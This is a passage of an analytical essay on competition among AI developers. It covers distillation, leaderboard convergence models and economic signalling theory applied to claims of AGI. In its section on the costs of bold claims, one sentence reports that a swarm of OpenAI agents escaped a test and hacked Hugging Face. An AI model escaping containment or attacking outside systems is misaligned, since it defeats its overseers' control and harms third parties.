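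The analysts conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but three data points are weak evidence for that. They used different benchmarks for each era, chosen partly by taste, and the last halving depends on which model opened the era. If it was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rather than Opus 4.5, the catch-up took six months, a much smaller improvement on 8.5 months. Catch-up times still seem to be getting shorter.

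A company that learned exactly how a rival's model worked on the day it came out would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. Epoch AI adds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final runs, so copying hasn't removed their need for research.

An older explanation doesn't depend on copying. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people are working on a problem, someone will solve it, and usually more than one person will. Merton thought that many discoveries credited to one person would have been multiple too if others hadn't dropped their work on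 hearing the news.

Labs developed reasoning models more independently than the word "copying" suggests. Cloutier and colleagues point out that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting a model compute for longer before it answers. R1 came out only four months after o1-preview. If its final training run took three of those months, DeepSeek would have had about a month to work out OpenAI's method from scratch. That isn't plausible, so DeepSeek must already have been far along in similar work.

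But the scientists Merton described did not know that anyone else had succeeded, whereas DeepSeek did. A scientist who hears that a rival has finished first has lost most of the credit and may well stop. A company in the same position has a strong reason to speed up, because customers will buy the second reasoning model if it is cheaper or better. A product also shows rivals that a method exists, even when its maker keeps the method secret. So Merton's theory explains fairly well why several companies were close to reasoning models in 2024, but less well why they all finished within months of each other. The near-simultaneous mathematical results of 2026 may not have been independent either.

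### Distillation

A developer can also learn directly from a rival's model through distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker developer sends the stronger model many requests and uses the answers as training data.

It doesn't take much data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its interactions with Claude. How much ability comes across depends on the size of the model that learns and on the test:

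| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On the easier mathematics test, a distilled model with a fifth of the original's parameters looks almost as good as the original. It is clearly worse on the harder tests, so a buyer who sees only easy benchmarks will think a distilled model is closer to the leader than it is. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company get several times more out of its compute, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute without closing it. Distillation alone probably can't produce a good reasoning model, since the developer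 usually also has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

Distillation has become a diplomatic dispute. Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude before September 2026, when three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that in talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. It also quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the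 gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Epoch AI's estimate is closer to the second view. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that some in Washington nevertheless want stricter measures against distillation to widen the American lead, though nobody she asked could say how large a lead would be enough. Such measures would not do much to separate the leading developers from one another, because distillation works best for a company with a much stronger model to learn from. It helps explain why followers are only months behind, but does little to explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are level.

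### Competing for the same scores

Developers also compete on the same leaderboards, and this could make their models alike, equally good, or both. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, treat it as a game. Each developer i divides its investment among several capabilities, such as coding, mathematics and writing. A production function, which differs between developers, turns the investment into an ability θ in each capability k. The developer's payoff is its average chance of beating a rival, minus the cost of the investment:

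payoff of i = average over rivals j of Σₖ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − c(total investment of i)

The function σ turns a gap in ability into a probability of winning, as Arena's formula does. The weights w are the same for everyone and reflect what the leaderboard rewards. Developers in the model therefore care only about cost and their ability relative to their rivals', and the model leaves out other factors such as customers and prices.

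Raman and colleagues distinguish similar profiles from crowded performance. Two developers have similar profiles if their strengths are in the same proportions, whatever their overall level. For example, developers with abilities of (2, 4) and (1, 2) in coding and writing have identical profiles, although the first is twice as good at both. Performance is crowded when developers are about equally good overall, whatever their profiles. Developers with abilities of (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same average but very different profiles.

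Competition doesn't always make developers' skill profiles alike. In one of the paper's examples, two developers compete on two equally weighted skills, and each is four times better than the other at turning investment into a different skill. Each ends up investing only in its strong skill, because the first unit of investment in its weak skill would cost 1/18 and be worth only 1/36 in extra wins. In another example, two developers with very different production functions end up with nearly identical profiles, because the leaderboard rewards one skill much more and both find a way to produce it.

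For performance to become crowded, a trailing developer has to improve most where it is furthest behind. Raman and colleagues write g for a developer's gap to the best rival in a category and Δθ for its next improvement there. Add up over all developers and categories, and the condition is

Σ g·Δθ ≥ β Σ g²

for some fixed β above zero. If this holds, and if extra investment also brings smaller and smaller gains, all the gaps shrink to nothing. The paper then gives circumstances that guarantee it. A trailing developer must still have plenty to gain from each unit of investment, the leaderboard must reward the improvement, and costs mustn't rise too steeply as spending grows.

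The follower catches up only if the leader's gains keep shrinking. Suppose the gap starts at 100 points and β is 0.2, so the follower improves by a fifth of the gap in each period. If the leader improves by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, the gap falls to 90, 77 and 64. If the leader improves by 20 points every period, the follower also improves by 20, so the gap stays at 100 and the follower stays five periods behind. This closely resembles the position of the open-weight developers, who have stayed a few months behind for years.

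In the model, the leader has to slow down because the value of winning is capped, which limits spending per period. Actual spending has risen instead, as the 5,000-fold increase in training compute shows. The theory explains why followers don't fall further behind better than it explains why any of them would catch up.

Raman and colleagues then looked at real data: Arena ratings for 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026, and usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Developers improved most where they lagged. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release, and the relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to measure. Some of this could be chance, since an unluckily low score tends to be followed by a higher one, but their checks suggest that noise alone doesn't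 explain it.

AI models became much closer in performance between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the top model and the tenth shrank by 53%, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. Developers still had different strengths. Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI and Anthropic fell into a different group. In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the developer was consistently above or consistently below average in every quarter, though specialisation as a whole has weakened lately.

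Customers also spread out among developers. The effective number of developers on OpenRouter rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure equals four when four companies each have a quarter of the traffic. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI use, and Epoch AI notes that most Claude users probably don't go through it.

Raman and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves leaderboards cause the crowding. Part of the crowding may occur because Arena's visitors find it harder to tell a good answer from a better one as models improve. The ratings would then bunch together even if the models' abilities did not.

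Training for the test has a similar effect. Cloutier and colleagues explain that a developer can raise its score on a public benchmark by building practice environments that closely imitate the tasks. Their own composite score ranked Kimi K3 above Fable 5, but they kept using Fable for their daily work.

### Choosing the date

Companies also decide when to release what they have. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 213 days before that. When releases are more frequent, two will more often fall close together by chance. If a rival releases a model every 51 days, a date picked at random has about a 16% chance of falling within four days of a release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra days after Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took first place on one index, but with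 releases this frequent, that is weak evidence of deliberate timing.

Companies could time their releases if they wanted to. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before it came out, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate about 114 days between Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February. Some of that time goes to safety testing, but the rest would let a company hold a model back until a rival releases one. If companies did this, launches would cluster more closely than the research behind them.

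### Could one developer pull away?

Some methods help big spenders more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each token. It might save a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. A small developer could try the idea, see almost no benefit and drop it. Epoch AI gives the Transformer as a real example and adds that experiments take most of the compute at AI companies, so a richer company can also test more ideas. This is a good argument that poor developers will struggle to overtake rich ones. It applies less to the leaders, who are all rich, unless one becomes much richer than the rest.

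Exclusive data could give one company an advantage. A developer whose coding agent has millions of users can see where they correct it, and rivals can't buy those records. Outsiders have little evidence of how much this data is worth. In the game that Raman and colleagues describe, lasting differences in the cost of producing a skill lead developers to different mixes of skills, so coding data would mostly give a developer a lead in coding. Distillation also reduces the advantage, since anyone who pays for the model can train another model on its outputs.

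The most serious possibility is that a leader's models speed up its own research. METR's study, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and judged that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and a twelvefold gain in work with only a twofold gain in progress suggests that something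 else was limiting the research.

Compute for experiments may help explain why developers stay close to each other, because a rival with enough money can buy compute but not Anthropic's unreleased models. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the labour alone, by giving every researcher an AI assistant as good as a colleague, speeds progress by a factor of only 1.46. Doubling the compute as well brings the factor to 2. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy more compute for them, and that counting that extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

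Anthropic may also train more efficiently than its peers. McCandlish said the company thinks so, though it can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The other leading developers probably think something similar about themselves.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

Ordinary benchmark scores can't settle whether rival developers are really level. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare two developers whose compute grows exponentially at different rates. They prove that on any measure with an upper limit, such as a score out of 100, the gap between the two eventually disappears. A measure without an upper limit can show a lasting gap, unless it grows extremely slowly.

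Two models that get 99% and 99.9% of short tasks right score almost the same on a benchmark. But in a job of 500 such steps, all of which must succeed, the better model finishes about 61% of the time and the other less than 1%. The length of the jobs that models can finish would therefore show a leader pulling away long before benchmark scores did.

Internal models are a better guide than public ones to how close rival developers are. OpenAI published its pretraining losses in November, including those of an unreleased model, and Anthropic published its own in December. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that Anthropic's charts show three unreleased models, the newest much more capable than Fable 5.2. If OpenAI's unreleased model is as far ahead of its public ones, the two companies are still level internally. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning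 adds, so confirming this would require both companies to report internal scores on the same index.

If rivals reproduce the next new method within four months, as they did with reasoning, methods are still spreading. If they need a year, secrecy has started to work. Outsiders would learn more, and sooner, from an audit like METR's at OpenAI or Google. A speed-up at Anthropic alone would turn a lead of weeks into one of months within a year. A similar speed-up everywhere would bring the next milestone closer but leave the companies in much the same order.

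## Why a developer gains from claiming a milestone first

Two developers with about equally good models can still compete over whose model buyers think is better. Since 1970, economists have modelled sellers who know more than their buyers. These economic models explain much about milestone claims, including the conditions under which a claim would not benefit the developer.

### Buyers who cannot see quality

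*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars as an example. Suppose the quality x of cars varies evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer would value it at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. But only the owner knows x. At any price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on sale is at most p/2. The average car on sale is therefore worth at most 0.75p to a buyer, which is less than the price, so nobody trades.

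The AI market hasn't collapsed like this. The owner of a good car can keep driving it if the price is too low, but a developer that has already paid to train a good model normally gains by selling it. Customers also learn about a chatbot by using it, and many can cancel after a month. But the developer of a better model still has the same problem as the seller of a good car. Suppose one model is worth $30 a month to a subscriber and another is worth $10, but he can't tell which is which. He will pay at most $20 for either, so the better developer loses up to $10 on each sale and the worse one gains it. If both models are worth $20, each developer would like buyers to believe its own is worth $30.

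Akerlof lists some remedies that markets have found. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller, and a brand name lets a disappointed customer retaliate by not buying again. A guarantee of AGI would need a definition that both sides could rely on in court. Brand names work better than guarantees in AI, but only for faults that customers notice.

A seller can also show its quality by doing something that would cost a worse seller too much to copy. Spence (1973) modelled this for education in *Job Market Signaling*. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers can't see which are which. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip the education if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1. The more productive ones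 get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly, even if the education teaches them nothing. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and employers couldn't use it to tell them apart.

A press statement fails Spence's condition because it costs a weak developer as much as a strong one. Giving a law firm a free month to try the model on its old cases comes closer to meeting it, because the net cost is higher for a developer whose model doesn't win the contract. Letting outsiders run private tests works similarly, because a weak developer risks a bad result that it can't take back.

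### What a free statement can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a claim can carry some information even when the speaker gives up nothing to make it. In the paper's model, one party knows something and another must act on what the first party says. The further apart their interests are, the vaguer the first party's claims become.

A standard example shows how this works. A model's ability m could be anywhere from 0 to 1, all values being equally likely. The buyer wants to spend an amount equal to m, while the developer wants the buyer to spend a bit more, m + b. Each dislikes a miss in proportion to its square. The developer can't credibly report an exact figure, because if the buyer believed it, the developer would add b to it. Two rough labels can work, say "ordinary" for abilities below some threshold a and "outstanding" for those above.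 A buyer who hears "ordinary" spends a/2, the average for that label, and one who hears "outstanding" spends (a + 1)/2. A developer whose model sits exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between the labels, so the spending it wants, a + b, must lie halfway between those two amounts:

a + b = (2a + 1)/4, which gives a = 1/2 − 2b

If b is 0.1, the threshold is 0.3, and "outstanding" covers 70% of all possible models. If b is 0.2, it covers 90%, so a buyer who hears it should expect an average ability of 0.55, barely more than the 0.5 he would have assumed without the announcement. Once b reaches 0.25, no label gives the buyer any information. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the 1982 paper's proof of the general theorem, so the result stands.

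"AGI" works like one of these broad labels. Developers gain a great deal if buyers overrate their models, so theory predicts that they will apply this flattering term to a very wide range of systems and that a careful buyer will learn little from it.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) offers one explanation for why anyone would use the word even if careful buyers discount it. In its model, lying has a cost, such as a risk of penalties or the effort of faking evidence, and the cost rises faster as the lie gets bigger. Almost every speaker still exaggerates. Listeners expect this and discount every statement, so a speaker who told the truth would seem worse than they are. The best speakers and the merely good ones all make the same claim, because it is the highest on the scale. When lying costs less, statements move further from the truth and more speakers make that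 top claim. Kartik points to share analysts, who tend to give inflated recommendations when their own firm has an underwriting relationship with the company.

In AI, a developer that describes its model modestly while its rivals talk about AGI may lead buyers to underrate it. Exaggeration can therefore persist even when it fools nobody. A claim counts as overstated, though, only if some of the audience takes it at face value. Some versions of the economic model include such listeners, and a subscriber who reads one headline about a launch is plausibly one of them.

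### News that buyers can check

The prediction changes for statements that buyers can check. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) considers a salesman who can withhold facts but can't misstate them, perhaps because of a law or because a demonstration would expose him. Suppose four developers have run the same test and scored 60, 70, 80 and 90. If none of them publishes, buyers assume the average, 75. The developers with 80 and 90 gain by publishing, so they do. Buyers now assume that a silent developer has 65, the average of the remaining scores, so the developer with 70 publishes too. Only the developer with 60 stays silent, so buyers can infer its score. Milgrom credits the argument to Sanford Grossman, who developed it in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981).

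This explains why a company with a record score publishes it on launch day, and it implies that buyers should be suspicious of gaps in a launch table. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the salesman has many facts but the buyer can take in only a few, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a company shows eight of the forty test results that buyers know it has, a sensible buyer will therefore assume that the other 32 are no better than the weakest of the eight. Moonshot AI published 35 results for Kimi K3, with no serious mathematics test among them. A buyer who reasoned this way would have guessed correctly that the model was weak at mathematics.

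Full disclosure depends on buyers knowing what information the seller has. *Good News and Bad News* assumes that buyers can tell when something is missing. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test is occasionally inconclusive, and buyers don't know whether it was. A seller with bad news can then stay silent and look like one with no news, so some information always stays hidden. AI buyers often face the same uncertainty. A company that publishes no score on a benchmark may have done badly on it or may not have run it.

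A bare claim of AGI comes with no result to check, so Milgrom's argument doesn't apply and the claim is cheap talk again. But launch posts often mix checkable results with bare claims, and a true score next to a vague claim can make the claim look better supported than it is.

### Announcing early to make buyers wait

So far the theory explains why a developer would claim a milestone but not why it would hurry. One reason to hurry is that customers who buy a rival's product today may be lost for some time.

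In the 1960s IBM announced its System/360 computers long before customers could have them, and the US Department of Justice later accused the company of making premature announcements to hurt its rivals. "Vaporware" is a product that its maker announces but delivers very late or never. In *Vaporware*, Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005) describe a customer's choice between buying an existing product now and waiting for a new one. The existing product gives the customer a benefit w in each of two periods, or 2w in total. A customer who waits gets nothing in the first period and w + s in the second, where s is large if the new product is good and small if it isn't. The customer waits if the expected value of s is more than w.

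Suppose s is 10 for a good product and 2 for a poor one, and customers think the two are equally likely. The expected value is 6, so customers whose w is below 6 will wait. If customers believed an announcement that the product was good, everyone with w below 10 would wait. The company would gain the customers with w between 6 and 10, even if the announcement were false. So a company that launches only once will always say its product is good, and customers will ignore the announcement.

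If a company launches two products in turn, lying about the first makes it harder to persuade customers to wait for the second. That matters most to a company that expects its next product to be good. In equilibrium, companies with strong research tell the truth about a poor product and companies with weak research lie about it. Customers can't be sure which kind a company is, but they learn something from its announcement, and Choi and colleagues conclude that announcements always leave customers better off in this model.

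Concern for reputation can make a company's announcements about delivery dates and test scores credible, but it does much less for claims about AGI. The effect depends on customers eventually finding out whether the product was good, and they will never find out whether a model was AGI if nobody defined the term. The reputation model also implies that no one believes the announcement before a company's last launch, because the company has no reputation left to protect. An executive who thinks the first company to build AGI will win for good may see the present as something like the last launch, and so have less reason to protect the company's reputation.

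Choi and colleagues' result also assumes that one customer's choice doesn't affect another's. But many products become more useful as more people use compatible ones, which economists call a network effect. Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) found that in such markets an early announcement can decide whether a new technology succeeds, and that this can raise or lower overall welfare. Customers who wait for the new product may benefit themselves but leave users of the old one stranded. The model covers only truthful announcements. Choi and colleagues examined false ones in *Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects* (2005). They also cite Dranove and Gandal's finding that the announcement of DIVX, a rival video disc format, slowed the adoption of DVD.

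Network effects are probably weaker for AI than for disc players, because a chatbot works just as well if nobody else uses it. They exist where companies build other software around a model, or where a team shares tools and habits.

An announcement may also be meant to deter rivals. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), in *Truth or Consequences*, modelled vaporware as a way to discourage other companies from developing a competing product. This fits AI badly, since other developers hurried to build their own reasoning models after OpenAI showed that such models worked.

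Early announcements can also hurt the company that makes them. Osborne Computer supposedly went bankrupt after its founder promoted future machines and customers stopped buying the current one. ITPro's *What is vaporware?* notes that later analysis blamed other competitive factors, but accepts the danger is real. A claim that AGI has already arrived avoids this danger because it gives customers a reason to buy now.

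### Two equal developers

Suppose developers A and B are equally good and share 100 units of sales a year. If only one makes a milestone claim, it takes 70 units and the other gets 30. If both or neither make one, they split the sales evenly. A developer that makes the claim loses 5 units through reduced trust. Each cell gives A's result, then B's.

| | B stays silent | B claims |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 50, 50 | 30, 65 |
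| A claims | 65, 30 | 45, 45 |

If B stays silent, A gets 65 units by claiming and 50 by staying silent. If B claims, A gets 45 by claiming and 30 by staying silent. Claiming is 15 units better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both claim. Each ends up with 45, though each would have had 50 if neither had claimed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. B might dislike such claims and make one only in self-defence.

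Claiming is worth 15 units, so an expected penalty of more than 15 removes the incentive. The expected penalty is the penalty times the chance of getting caught, so if regulators catch one overstated claim in five, the penalty has to exceed 75 units, which is more than the lone claimant sells in a year.

Better-informed buyers would have a similar effect. Suppose that buyers who account for a share s of sales test the models themselves, find them equal and split evenly whatever anyone claims. Claims move only the other buyers, so a claim wins 20(1 − s) units instead of 20. It still costs 5, so claiming stops paying once s exceeds 0.75. With a penalty as well, a claim pays only if

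20(1 − s) > 5 + expected penalty

If half of sales go to buyers who run tests, an expected penalty of just over 5 is enough.

The table leaves out timing, so it can't show what a developer gains by being first. Suppose A claims at the start of the year and B answers after a fraction f of the year has passed. A sells 70 units a year until then and 50 a year afterwards. After each pays for its claim, A ends the year with 45 + 20f and B with 45 − 20f. If A is sure that B will eventually make a claim regardless, A should go first.

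But if B would claim only in reply, A would get 45 + 20f by claiming first and 50 if both stayed silent. Claiming first is better for A only if f is above a quarter, meaning B takes more than three months to answer. The median leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index has held the top spot for about seven weeks. If B answered that fast, A would end the year with about 47.7 units, less than if it had stayed silent. So a company loses by claiming first against a quick rival, and both can stay silent for as long as each trusts the other to do the same.

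However, only about 13% of the buyers that A wins in those seven weeks need to stay after B replies for the first claim to be profitable. The case for claiming first therefore depends on how much rivals distrust each other and how easily customers switch.

### How buyers choose and switch

The best public data on switching between models come from OpenRouter. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that new models there gain users quickly and that their usage levels off within weeks. Some releases mostly took usage from competitors, while others brought in new usage. Many apps used several models at once.

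These facts support parts of the example and undermine others. Fast early adoption makes attention in the first weeks valuable. But a developer can gain a customer who uses three models without taking that customer from a rival, and total sales aren't fixed at 100. One claim also seems unlikely to move 20 units when traffic on OpenRouter has been spreading across more developers. However, OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more often than a bank with a yearly contract or a subscriber with two years of saved chats.

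Evidence from other markets suggests that rankings affect sales, though by less than in the example. Pope (2009), in *Reacting to Rankings*, found that hospitals that rose in a well-known list of American hospitals attracted more patients, and that changes in rank moved the average hospital's non-emergency Medicare volume by about 5% a year. In the two-developer example, 5% of a company's sales is 2.5 units, which is less than the 5 units a claim loses through reduced trust. AI customers may well respond more strongly than patients, who usually want a hospital close to home. Still, the conclusion that both developers claim holds only if a claim wins more sales than it loses through reduced trust, and the 5-unit loss is a guess.

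Rankings may also matter less for companies that people already know. Luca (2016), in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, found that an extra star on Yelp raised an independent restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9% but had no effect on chains. Akerlof had used chain restaurants as an example of how customers can rely on a brand instead of inspecting what they buy. By this logic, a top score should help Moonshot AI more than Google, and a famous developer would need something more striking than a score to change people's minds.

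AI buyers seem to pay for more than measured ability. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of comparable ability, yet the closed models kept plenty of customers. Abilities that benchmarks miss, reliability, support and habit may explain some of the difference, and a reputation for being ahead could also contribute. The effect of a claim is difficult to isolate because companies tend to make their boldest claims on the day they release a better product.

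The share of buyers who test for themselves is even less certain. Beaudoin and Krause (2025), in *Detecting AI Vaporware*, advise companies to ask for a demonstration before anything else and to treat a mock-up of the screens as a red flag. Such advice is probably aimed at buyers who don't already do this. Derrick Pledger, the chief information officer of the government contractor Maximus, told TechTarget that organisations are buying AI tools without a clear idea of the problems they want to solve. That is one executive's opinion, but a company can't test a model on a task it hasn't identified.

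The example depends on the testers' share of sales, so large customers count for more. If a few hundred big companies test carefully and account for most business revenue, the share could be near 0.75 among business users and far lower among subscribers. A milestone claim would then be worth making mainly for its effect on subscribers and on people who never buy the product.

### Investors, recruits, governments and suppliers

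OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to list their shares on the stock market. Unlike subscribers, who pay for this month's model, shareholders pay for a company's profits over decades, so a claim of AGI that does nothing for sales can still raise the share price. A company worth $500 billion has to sell about 4% of itself to raise $20 billion. If a successful launch raises its value to $550 billion, it has to sell only about 3.6%, and the existing owners keep a stake worth almost $2 billion that they would otherwise have given up. In the two-developer example, the owners would still gain this even if every customer ran tests.

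Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI suits investors' hopes unusually well. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined date is nearly impossible to check, so it can attract money for years. The paper is theoretical, draws on statements and documents from the people promoting AGI, and is openly hostile to the venture capital industry. It explains how these promises could influence investors but does not measure whether they did. The argument also fits distant promises better than a claim that AGI has arrived, because people can then examine the product.

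Investors have plenty of figures, but those also depend on definitions. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, its recent sales scaled up to a full year, was $70 billion. In October, Axios reported that the real figure was $20 billion lower. Its sources said the larger number had been adjusted upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Neither method is absurd, but the choice changed the result by 40%, even though accountants have standard ways to measure revenue. A stock market listing would force both companies to publish audited accounts, which would settle disputes like this one, but auditors don't certify AGI.

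Recruits are harder to impress with a milestone claim because most check it for themselves, for example by asking friends who work at the company. The claim may still attract people who want to work on what they see as the most important project in the world, or who expect their shares to become valuable. It could also put off those who think the company is exaggerating.

A ministry that signs a contract for several years has to rely on a developer's reputation for staying ahead. Officials also decide what the companies may do. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thinks that warnings about dangerous AI also benefit the companies, and he sums up their message as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it" (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'*). But a government that believed this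 might also regulate the company more strictly, so a developer can't be sure how officials will react to a claim made for customers.

Suppliers perhaps have the simplest interest in AGI claims. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that build large models. If one of them persuades the world that it has reached AGI, Nvidia gains from that company's growth and from rivals ordering more chips to keep up. In the two-developer example, A and B both lose by claiming, but a supplier to both could gain. The supplier also risks less of its reputation, since the model isn't its product.

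When Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, buyers learned less than they would have from an independent judge. Business Today (2026) reported that OpenAI's president reshared the statement and thanked the company's "close partners". In Sobel and Crawford's theory, an endorsement is more informative the more closely the endorser's interests match the listener's, and Nvidia's interests are much closer to OpenAI's than to buyers'. Huang could still be right, and he may know more about the model than most people do.

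### If the executives believe it

Many people who run AI companies seem to believe what they say about AGI. Barfield also reports a possible explanation from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge. People who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies that use them, while academics who doubt the methods stay where they are. The two groups would then disagree sincerely, even if nobody was trying to sell anything.

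The optimists also have a better record than their critics allowed. When Barfield's article appeared in March 2025, over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was saying it might come as early as 2026. By the summer of 2026, models were approaching the level of a skilled generalist at some kinds of long task. Whether Amodei was right depends on how AGI is defined, but his forecast was reasonable and drew on inside information, and it would have been a mistake to call it mere marketing.

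A developer that believes its own claim can't fairly be accused of lying, but it still has most of the incentive to make the claim. In the two-developer example, the claimant gains 20 units because buyers respond to the claim, and they respond the same way whether or not the claimant believes it. If companies that make bold claims grow faster, raise money more cheaply and hire more people, they will come to lead the industry even if no one decides to exaggerate. Investors can produce the same result by backing the founders who sound most certain.

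An executive who honestly thinks AGI is near still has to decide whether to say so at a product launch, whether and how to define it, and which test results to present with the claim. Those decisions usually go through people whose job is to sell the product. Two executives with the same beliefs might say quite different things if one had a rival launching the same week.

The difference between honest optimism and deliberate exaggeration matters to buyers because honest optimism is easier to correct for. If an executive always overrates the company's models by about the same amount, a buyer who has followed past launches can adjust for it. Someone who exaggerates for gain will exaggerate more when the stakes are higher, for instance before a share sale or just after a competitor's release, so making the same correction every time won't be enough.

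Outsiders could check whether incentives shape AGI claims. If belief alone drives the claims, executives should keep the same definition from year to year and tell customers the same things they write in contracts and internal memos. Their claims should also follow their own models' progress, regardless of what competitors launch. If incentives matter, claims should cluster around launches and fundraising, and definitions should loosen when a rival gets ahead. Frequent releases make this hard to test. A company's private documents would be better evidence, and lawsuits sometimes make them public.

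## Why developers sometimes avoid the claim

Claiming a milestone can attract customers and investors, but it can also harm the developer. A bold claim may bring new obligations, alarm the public, raise customers' expectations too high or show competitors what to copy. For several years, OpenAI also had a contract with Microsoft under which declaring AGI could have had financial consequences worth billions of dollars.

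### What a bold claim can cost

Governments have attached few duties to the word "AGI". The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) noted that the American government's review of the model was voluntary and explicitly not pre-approval. The European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

Under a company's own safety rules, reporting a dangerous capability can cost it sales. OpenAI rated Astra as its first model to cross the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI limited the first phase of the release to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI gave up some early sales, which makes the "critical" rating more believable than a statement about AGI that costs nothing. The prospect of lost sales also gives companies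 a reason to understate what their models can do. They write these thresholds themselves and run many of the tests, so a company in a hurry to release a model would benefit from a result just below the threshold.

Public fear of AI is another reason for caution. OpenAI added to that fear in July 2026, when a swarm of its agents escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In Sources' podcast episode *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, Altman said OpenAI had since slowed parts of its research and delayed a major training run. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he said he expected progress on safety to set the pace of releases from then on. Siegler thought announcing AGI in this climate would only feed the backlash against AI.

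Siegler also complained that AGI had supposedly arrived, yet his computer still couldn't get his mother home from the airport. Customers who expect a machine to do everything will notice its failures. Altman himself has tried to lower expectations. In The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, he says that he and the rest of the industry have been too ambitious about timelines.

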